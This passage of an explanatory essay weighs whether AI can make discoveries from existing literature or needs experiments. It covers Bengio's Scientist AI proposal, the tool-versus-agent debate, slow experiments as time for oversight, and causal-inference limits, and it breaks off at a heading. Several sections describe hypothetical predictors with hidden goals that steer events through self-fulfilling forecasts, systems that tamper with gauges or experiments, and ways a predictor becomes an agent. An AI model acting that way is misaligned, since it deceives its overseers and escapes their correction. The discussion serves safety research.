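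Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers tighten and cut off the blood. One group of 25 articles described how fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it flow more easily. Another group of 34 articles suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson recalls in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that the two groups together implied that fish oil might help these patients, a hypothesis no one had proposed. He found the connection by accident and later developed a computer-aided method for finding others. By 1996 he and Neil Smalheiser had found seven such pairs of literatures.

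Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned patients 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. They concluded that fish oil helped these patients but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which another illness causes.

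Swanson took the trial as support for his method, and it does show that reading can produce a new hypothesis worth testing. It is weaker evidence that the treatment works. If fish oil had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large in its favour about one time in eight, by an exact calculation from those 20 patients.

The articles alone could not have settled the question. Fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or have some other effect that cancels the benefit. Swanson's argument also did not predict that the treatment would work for one form of the condition and not the other. Someone had to test fish oil on patients. Not every hypothesis hidden in the record needs a new experiment, though. Smalheiser points out that one article may propose an idea that another has already tested, without anyone noticing the connection. An AI system could then find both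 the hypothesis and the evidence for it by reading.

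## The view that experiments are needed but the AI need not be an agent

Swanson found the fish oil hypothesis by reading, and doctors in Albany tested it on patients. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants AI systems and people to divide scientific work in much the same way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a predictor called Scientist AI. It would form theories, estimate how likely each one is and suggest experiments for people to run.

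People who hold this view agree with Silver and Sutton that science needs new data. But they think nobody yet knows how to give a powerful agent safe goals, and argue that a system can design good experiments without having goals of its own.

### A research cycle with people in it

Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would produce theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would keep many competing theories at once and weight them by Bayes' rule:

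P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

As in Solomonoff induction, simpler theories start with a higher probability. P(data | theory) is higher for theories that fit the data well.

For example, the research cycle might be used to test whether semaglutide prevents dementia, which patient records alone may never settle. The system would assign some probability to the theory that the drug protects the brain and some to the theory that it does not. It might then propose a trial that starts treatment years before symptoms usually appear. Doctors would run the trial and add its results to the data, and the system would recalculate the probabilities and propose another experiment. In some fields, people could run the experiment in a simulator instead.

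Bengio and colleagues add that most research concerns a single field, so people could often use narrow systems that know only about that field, trained with the help of a more general Scientist AI.

### How much an experiment would teach

A laboratory can run only a few of the possible experiments, so the system needs a way to rank them. Bengio and colleagues use information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about competing theories once researchers know the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the general approach, called Bayesian experimental design, statisticians calculate how useful each available experiment is likely to be, given what they believe, and run the best one.

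Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The information gain of an experiment is

IG = H(theories now) − expected H(theories after the result)

Suppose a new antibiotic kills bacteria either by breaking their cell walls or by stopping them from making proteins, and the two theories are equally likely. Under a microscope, treated cells will burst with probability 0.9 if the wall theory is true and 0.1 if the protein theory is true. If they burst, the probability of the wall theory rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if they don't, it falls to 0.1. The remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits in both cases, so

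IG = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Another test measures how fast a colony of the bacteria shrinks. It comes out positive with probability 0.6 under the wall theory and 0.4 under the protein theory, so one result moves the probability of the wall theory only to 0.6 or 0.4. This leaves an entropy of 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.03 bits. Researchers would need about 25 independent runs of the colony test, on average, to become at least as confident as they would be after one look through the microscope.

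*Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores an experiment by its information gain divided by its cost, with a score of zero if it is over budget. On that measure, the colony test would be the better choice if it cost less than an eighteenth as much as the microscope test.

A result can be unpredictable without being informative. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but we learn nothing about the antibiotic by tossing a coin, because heads is equally likely under both theories.

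The calculation depends on the accuracy of the system's beliefs. If the system gave the wall theory a probability of 99%, the microscope test would appear to offer only about 0.02 bits, so a wrongly confident system would undervalue the test. The calculation also counts only the theories the system has thought of. If the antibiotic actually works by damaging DNA and no theory includes that, the calculation gives no experiment credit for revealing it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, which would help but would not guarantee that the right one was included.

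There is some evidence that a predictor and a formula can choose experiments well. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test in which language models picked biology experiments one after another. When the researchers asked a model called Ibis0 to choose directly, it did no better than simple strategies. When they instead asked it for probabilities and calculated information gain from them, the chosen experiments yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those picked by the best leading model. The advantage disappeared on one of the datasets, but overall the result supports Bengio's division of labour, because the model only made predictions and a fixed rule chose the experiments.

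### Training a system to propose experiments

Nobody could list every possible experiment and calculate the gain from each. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a separate generator to propose good ones, using only simulated results. The generator suggests an experiment, and the system picks a theory at random according to its current probabilities. It then picks a result according to what that theory predicts, and calculates

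log₂ [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)]

In the microscope test, if the wall theory is true and the cells burst, this comes to log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. If the wall theory is true and they don't burst, it is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. The cells burst nine times in ten, so the average is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53

which is the information gain again. The protein theory gives the same average. After many such examples, a neural network learns to estimate the gain from a description of the experiment alone. The generator then trains on these estimates with a method called a GFlowNet, which learns to produce a variety of good options rather than only the best one. If it proposed experiments exactly in proportion to their gain, it would suggest the microscope test about 18 times as often as the colony test.

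The generator's reward does not depend on real laboratory results, which is the main difference from the agents Silver and Sutton describe. The drawback is that the generator learns to propose experiments the system predicts will be informative, and it may settle on ones whose value the neural network overestimates. People would waste some time on these, but the disappointing results would be added to the data and could correct the mistake.

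### Filtering out dangerous proposals

Information gain doesn't measure harm. For example, releasing a new virus in a city might be the most informative way to test how it spreads. Scientist AI would therefore also estimate the probability that a proposal would cause harm, and a guardrail (a check on outputs before anyone acts on them) would block the proposal if that probability was above a set threshold.

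People would write the safety rules in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, so the system would consider several readings of each rule. Suppose a rule forbids endangering the public, and the proposal is to test a modified bacterium in an open field. The system might estimate a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule if it covers only harm to people, but a 3% chance if it also covers damage to crops. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the test because the risk is too high under one plausible reading. *AI Safety* adds that, besides approving or blocking a proposal, the surrounding software could ask for a revised plan or refer the decision to a person.

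In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If releasing a proposal would raise the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.2%, the guardrail would check whether doubling the odds was too much. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may be false in an epidemic. Ten proposals that each doubled the odds would together multiply them by about a thousand, so Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would also need a way to limit the total risk.

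A bigger problem is that informative experiments are often the ones whose dangers people understand least. An experiment is informative when theories predict different results, and they may also predict different levels of danger. If the system assigns a 2% probability to a theory that predicts disaster with certainty, its overall estimate of the risk will be at least 2%, and a 1% threshold will stop the experiment. But if none of the theories includes the hazard, the estimate may be too low for even a strict threshold to stop the experiment.

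Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with the sources of information gain. A correct calculation would assign no information gain to a rigged gauge, because the system would expect the same reading whichever theory was true. The danger is greater when the calculation is approximate, or when the question is about something the experiment can change. For example, a system asked whether a colony of bacteria will survive until Friday could settle the question by sterilising the dish.

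Their remedy is to exclude such tricks from the experiments the system may consider, and to ask it about a hypothetical world in which its own computations are outside the experiment's reach. A plan to alter the system's code would then gain nothing. This seems a reasonable protection for the computer, but someone would still have to specify which ways of handling the gauges and bacteria count as tampering. The hypothetical world must also be consistent with the data. A conditional probability is

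P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

and if B is impossible, this becomes 0/0. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, which could leave room for a hidden goal to influence the answer. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The harm filter works only if its risk estimates can be trusted. A predictor that had acquired a goal could report a low risk for any experiment that served it. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by never rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, an approach they call consequence-invariant training in their 2026 paper.

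Each training run must use a fixed dataset. Suppose a predictor exaggerated the promise of an easy experiment so that researchers would collect data that were simple to predict. The new data would not enter the current run, so the exaggeration would only make the predictor less accurate in that run. If people recorded the results, they could use them only in a separate run with a larger dataset. The rule also stops developers from saving several versions of a predictor, trying them out in the world and keeping the one with the best results.

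The dataset would separate what people observed from what they claimed. If a company states that its product is safe, the dataset would record that the company said so, and the predictor would separately estimate whether that is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply imitating people, including their attempts to persuade.

An accurate predictor could still steer events if its forecasts came true because people acted on them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast that gives a move up a probability between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor with the hidden goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast a likely rise whenever the number was below 10 and a likely fall whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy would not expose the goal.

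They use a symmetry to rule this out. If two futures are mirror images and were equally likely beforehand, the predictor has to treat them alike, so its forecast of a rise at +5 must equal its forecast of a fall at −5. A predictor steering towards 10 would break this rule, because it would forecast a likely rise at both points. A predictor steering towards zero would satisfy it, so the symmetry doesn't exclude every hidden goal. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every predictor it produces. Training would therefore not favour a predictor with a hidden goal, but it might still produce one by chance.

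### What the safety theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem limits that chance. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a limit set by the designers, even with the guardrail in place. At any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

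The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. For R, they imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

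They call this figure illustrative. The theorem does not assume independence, which matters because a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise a subtle form of manipulation, could cause thousands of similar mistakes at once. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

The theorem is meant to cover harms that require many coordinated mistakes, or very large ones. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it offers little reassurance about a laboratory experiment in which one such mistake could release a pathogen. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, attacks that use misleading questions or data, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that developers build around a predictor. Even a perfectly honest predictor may miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

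### Whether choosing data takes an agent

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only answer questions will lose out to agents, partly because a learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a drug becomes toxic to cells at some dose between 0 and 1 gram, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. Researchers who pick doses at random would need on the order of a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within a milligram. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten, because halving the range ten times narrows it to 1/1,024 of a gram.

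Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a system that cannot act, because it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. Gwern notes that the agent would need enough data to learn when to stop. This argument is only about what the two systems can achieve, not whether the agent would be safe.

Scientist AI would keep the full benefit in the dose example. Choosing tests by information gain also leads to testing the middle of the range, and the number of tests is the same whether the learner or a technician adds the drug. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a computer, such as which images to study or how long to work on a problem, and these don't require a preference about the outside world either. The argument is a good reason to let a system choose its questions, but a weaker reason to give it goals.

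The case for letting an AI act without human approval is stronger for skills that need constant correction. Gwern points out that a dataset of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip, so the robot has to keep trying and adjusting, and nobody could approve each movement. Waiting for approval is also a disadvantage when experiments are quick. If a laboratory test takes ten hours and a person takes one hour to approve it, removing the person makes the cycle only 10% faster. If the experiment is a one-minute computer simulation and approval still takes an hour, removing the person makes the cycle 61 times faster. Companies that test software would therefore have much more to gain from removing people than drug-testing companies would.

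Another critic, in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a system cannot find the correct causal model without either causal assumptions or actions. This is true, but Scientist AI would have both. Its theories include causal assumptions, and people would carry out the actions and give it the results. One commenter on that essay noted that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally come before their effects.

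### When people follow every proposal

If a laboratory carried out every proposal from an AI system without question, the system and the staff together would behave like an agent. A reader commenting on a summary by Bengio and colleagues gave the example of a program that only rates chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the highest-rated move, the program is in effect playing chess, even though the program itself has not changed.

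Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. In the summary of their 2025 paper, they warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. The research cycle has a similar structure, except that its goal is to reduce uncertainty about a question people have chosen.

They reply that any goals would be where people could inspect them. The staff could read and change the question, the formula for information gain and the harm threshold. In an agent trained by reward, the goal may be hidden among billions of numbers in a neural network. Being able to inspect goals is an advantage, but a visible goal can still be dangerous. People may also stop checking. Gwern argues that the more people trust a system, the less they will check its answers, and compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions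 without thinking.

A proposal could also recommend building an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI system for the best plan to achieve a goal, the system is one of the available resources, and the best plan may be to let it act. Asking only for experiments that distinguish between theories makes this less likely, because the request is not for a plan to change the world. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents.

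### From one training run to the next

Each predictor trains on a fixed dataset, but the experiments it proposes produce data for the next one, so its proposals affect what later predictors learn.

A predictor gets no reward for helping its successors, and Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, so it is hard to see how training would teach it to plan across runs. The developers are more likely to cause problems. If a company trained ten versions, followed each one's proposals for a year and based its next design on the most successful, it would be selecting systems for their effects on the world. That would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariant training is supposed to remove, and the pressure would be stronger if the company did this every week instead of every year.

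A predictor could use new results without being retrained. Bengio and colleagues would let surrounding software look up information or use other tools and include what it found in the next question, provided that nobody used the outcome to train the predictor to steer events. But they also say that feeding a system's own outputs and new observations back into its next question can turn it into an agent. Whether a laboratory had turned its predictor into an agent this way would depend on how much people decided between questions.

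Commercial demand also favors agents. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents. Bengio now believes that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem does not cover such an agent. Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

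## The view that slow experiments leave time for oversight

Scientist AI is less likely to arrive too late if other systems improve slowly, and some people expect physical experiments to slow them down. If a system has to wait for cells to grow, metals to corrode and patients to recover before it can learn something new, it will make discoveries gradually even if it thinks very fast. People would then have time to watch what it does and correct it.

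Silver and Sutton count the slowness of real-world experiments, which they call a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement, among the safety benefits of learning from experience. Their example is a new drug, which can't be fully tested on patients overnight even if AI designed it. The example doesn't quite fit, because AI researchers can keep improving AI while a drug trial runs.

### Limits outside the machine

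In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains the delays more fully. He applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence may also be of little use when something else limits a project. That limit could be the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, a system too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, or the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, already have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

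Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because researchers would still have to repeat and adjust their experiments some "irreducible" number of times. This is a weak limit, since biology would still move about ten times faster than it does now. Amodei is also writing about the benefits of AI, and does not argue that the delays would make AI safe.

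The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan connect slow progress with safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. In a guide on the *AI as Normal Technology* website, Kapoor and Narayanan say risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Before a new model affects most people, companies have to turn it into products and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. An AI system could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits are outside the system.

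Medicine is the clearest case of such a limit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time". Doctors who test a treatment for cancer, dementia or a chronic disease have to follow patients for years to find out whether it is safe and effective. Plant breeders who want a crop that survives drought have to wait too, for at least one growing season.

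### What faster thinking can save

Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking followed by ten months of tests. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the tests would still take ten months.

| | Thinking | Tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 7 hours | 10 months | about 10 months |
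| Tests 10 times faster as well | 7 hours | 1 month | about 1 month |

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies to whole organisations. If tests take up a share w of the time now, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.5 and s = 1,000, the overall speed-up is just under 2, and it can never exceed 1/w. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if waiting now takes up less than a tenth of the time, or if AI systems also shorten the tests or run more projects side by side.

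The last row of the table matters most for oversight because faster tests would leave less time for safety review. A week of review would lengthen a one-month project by nearly a quarter.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, most of it spent in the shop. But they argue that a very fast thinker would notice that tests had become the slow part and work on speeding them up.

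### Getting round a slow test

They list several ways to do this, and drug trials are a hard case for all of them.

More thought can make a test unnecessary if earlier observations contain the answer. The reanalysis of the hormone studies shows that this can happen in medicine, but there are no data to reanalyse for a drug that no one has taken. If a company now runs ten trials for every drug that works, better predictions might reduce that to two, but the company would still need the trial that shows the drug works.

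More effective drugs also need smaller trials. Amodei points out that much of the delay comes from measuring drugs that barely work. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. Researchers would then need about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55%, at the usual significance level. If the drug raises recovery to 80%, they need fewer than 80. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough.

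A quick test can sometimes replace a slow one. Astronomers waited years for an eclipse to test general relativity, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that a civilisation with satellites could have tested it with clocks in orbit in less than a day. In medicine, a blood test might replace a ten-year wait for heart attacks. But such substitutes can mislead. Hormone treatment lowered women's LDL cholesterol, which should have protected their hearts, yet the rate of heart disease rose in the Women's Health Initiative. Researchers have to compare a substitute with the slow outcome at least once to find out how far to trust it.

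An AI system could also run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but errors shared by all the tests would remain. For example, a thousand mouse studies would all be limited by the differences between mice and people. More patients cannot always make up for less time. Following 20,000 people for one year produces as many patient-years as following 1,000 people for twenty, but it will not reveal a cancer that takes ten years to develop. Volunteers are also scarce, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that as AI designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

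Another option is to test several questions in one complicated experiment and rely on plentiful reasoning to separate the results. Engineers already pack as many experiments as they can into a space probe. Doctors can similarly give each patient a random combination of three drugs and learn about all three from the same people. This saves money and requires fewer volunteers, but the follow-up still takes years.

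Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine new devices, such as a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI system. These might speed up the work before a trial, partly by replacing technicians, who might have noticed that something was wrong.

Finally, a designer can skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Their example is GPS, whose satellites they say carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. More precisely, engineers gave a 1977 test satellite a relativity correction that they could switch on from the ground, measured its clock for about 20 days, and then switched the correction on. The design meant they would not have to launch another satellite if they were wrong, but they still relied on a measurement to decide whether to use the correction.

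Before a laboratory has identified the cause of a severe infection, doctors cover several possibilities at once by giving antibiotics that kill many kinds of bacteria. This is reasonable because the antibiotics have already passed trials. Giving patients ten untested drugs in the hope that one was right would expose them to the side effects of all ten.

Together these methods could make drug trials fewer, smaller and better, and they might remove most of the waiting in fields where nothing has to grow or age. But they could not show this year what a new drug does after twenty years of use. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the need for data to slow AI down much less than people assume.

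### The Human Genome Project

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

The project finished only modestly early, in 13 years instead of 15, but its pace changed much more. If researchers did more than half the work in the last two years, they were working over five times as fast as in the previous eleven. Anyone who had judged the project by its first decade would have expected it to take far longer. A slow start is therefore poor evidence that people will have plenty of time later.

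The genome was also an unusually favourable case. The sequence already existed, so the speed of reading it depended on chemistry and machines that engineers could improve. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude, with drug development, whose inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years, a rate that amounts to a tenfold rise in 30 years. Better tools have not been enough to make medicine as a whole faster or cheaper.

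### Shortages of data

A lack of training data could also slow AI down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether it would stop AI systems from taking over AI research and improving themselves at an accelerating pace inside a data centre. The analysis distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- Quantity: too little data of a kind the developers already have, such as encyclopaedia articles.
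- Quality: too few good examples of a skill, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard problems.
- Coverage: no data on a skill at all, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human AI researchers, but expects them to matter less after that. It thinks the quantity of data should not be a serious problem, because better software lets AI reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

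Improving the quality of training data is harder. Developers now do this largely by paying experts for demonstrations or by building exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, which takes more computing power. Coverage is also a problem, because today's models learned how AI works from millions of human explanations. If an AI system invents a new method, there will be no textbooks or discussions from which its successors can learn it. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

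Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes. It also expects progress to keep accelerating, because the problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. This conclusion depends on the slowdown being about the same at every stage. If the first improvement took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

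Forethought then expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. This argument is reasonable for jobs that people already know how to do. But recordings of 1,000 nurses would teach an AI system about nursing, not about the long-term effects of a drug that patients have only just started taking. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that AI could quickly take over existing work than that it could quickly answer medical questions.

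### AI research and computing power

The need to run experiments slows AI research less than other fields, because most of its experiments run on computers. Anthropic regularly asks its Claude models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 a Claude model made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

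In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Researchers had measured the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

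The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests one reason computing power can still limit research. If each realistic test occupied 10,000 chips for ten days, a company with 100,000 chips could finish about 365 tests a year, whether its AI systems had a thousand ideas or a million. Better judgement would help it choose more useful tests, and some ideas would need only small ones. Even so, Anthropic expects the supply of computing power, along with the discovery of more efficient methods, to determine how fast AI research advances if AI systems take it over completely.

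Forethought also considers computing power a more serious obstacle than data. Forecasts of accelerating progress often depend on a number, r, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. But some new methods work well only in larger training runs. If progress would be half as fast without growth in computing power for training, the estimate of r should be halved. An estimate of 1.6 would become 0.8, and progress would slow down. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion.

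Unlike the time biological processes take, this limit can loosen whenever a company buys more chips or finds a method that needs fewer. Governments could try to tighten it, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubted in May 2026 that such controls could keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading systems within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

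### Using the time

Slow experiments help oversight only if someone uses the time to check the results and act on them. The Women's Health Initiative planned to follow women on combined hormones for about eight and a half years, with an independent board checking the results as they came in. After about five years, the board concluded that the harms outweighed the benefits and recommended stopping. The board had the data, rules for judging them and a clear way to act. If nobody had checked the results until the end, the women would have faced those risks for another three years.

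AI systems could also propose more experiments than reviewers have time to check, even if every experiment stayed slow. A reviewer who works 160 hours a month can spend 16 hours on each of ten proposals, but less than ten minutes on each of a thousand. Anthropic has already had this problem with software. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck.

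People outside AI companies might not know that they need to act. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to build better AI. Their systems could then become extremely capable while the rest of the world saw little change, until the effects arrived suddenly. Narayanan expects more warning, partly because people can choose to measure progress carefully, but accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would be evidence against a speed limit. Both want more openness about how companies use AI internally.

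Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption does not restrain attackers either, since an attacker can misuse a new system without waiting for businesses to reorganise. They want governments to prepare by spreading defences across society, but say governments have been reluctant to pay for this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn that policymakers who don't invest now may later have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions.

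Anthropic wants governments and companies to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, which would deliberately create time for oversight. Leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide.

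## What the record can and cannot settle in principle

The four views disagree first about whether enough thought about existing data could replace experiments. Researchers have answered part of this question mathematically by proving which causal questions observational data cannot answer and the minimum number of experiments needed to answer them.

### Two explanations for the same data

Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) ask in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* whether someone given only the altitudes and temperatures, as two unlabelled columns of numbers, could tell which was the cause.

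Call the columns X and Y, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Suppose X causes Y:

Y = −0.8X + noise

The noise here is independent of X and follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a variance of 0.36. By a formula that Mooij and colleagues give, exactly the same data could come from a world in which Y causes X:

X = −0.8Y + noise

with noise of the same variance, now independent of Y. In both worlds X and Y have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, and when everything follows bell curves those numbers fix the whole distribution. A million more readings would fit both equations equally well.

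The two worlds differ only when someone intervenes. If a researcher sets X to 2, Y will average −1.6 in the first world but stay at 0 in the second, because X is only an effect there. The test is easy with real weather stations. Moving a station up a mountain lowers its temperature, but cooling it doesn't change its altitude.

A common cause can also produce a correlation, as smoking does between stained fingers and lung cancer. Hidden causes can conceal a real effect too, as in an example from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It amounts to four equally common types of patient:

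| Share of patients | Takes the treatment? | Recovers without it? | Recovers with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | No | No |
| 25% | No | No | Yes |
| 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose half of the patients who take a treatment recover, as do half of those who don't. Recovery would still rise to 75% if everyone took it, because it helps only patients who never take it. Unless someone has recorded which patients the treatment would help, the data are identical to those for a treatment that does nothing.

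### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They describe the world with a structural causal model, in which each observed variable depends on some of the others and on hidden factors with fixed probabilities. Questions about such a model fall into three layers. The lowest is about seeing (how likely is recovery among people who took the drug?), the next about doing (how likely would recovery be if we gave everyone the drug?), and the highest about imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?).

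According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles every question in the layer above. "Almost never" here means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For any model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces identical observations but gives at least one intervention a different effect. If the variables are correlated, one hidden cause can produce the whole correlation in the second model, so that changing one variable does nothing to the others. If the variables are unrelated in the data, the second model can include an effect that the observations don't reveal, as in the table.

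A faster or cleverer reasoner would have the same problem. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of computing time, memory or data would solve it. An AI system that had read every hospital record could still prefer the simpler of two models, as Solomonoff induction does, but it would be relying on an assumption about simplicity, not on the records. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which the amount missing grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data.

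Observational data can sometimes answer a causal question, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem to mean otherwise. In the example of the drug and the frail patients, a statistician who knew that frailty was the only confounder could calculate the drug's effect without a trial. Much of their field consists of working out which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

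But the assumptions have to come from outside the record. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related theorem and conclude that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify such inferences in general. Knowing the order of events is not enough either. In the table, treatment always comes before the outcome, and the treatment still looks useless.

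Experimental results can also fit more than one causal explanation. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save a quarter of the patients and kill another quarter. To find out directly, doctors would have to see how the same patient fares both with and without the drug. So an AI system with a laboratory would still need some assumptions, though fewer than one with only hospital records.

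### How many experiments are enough

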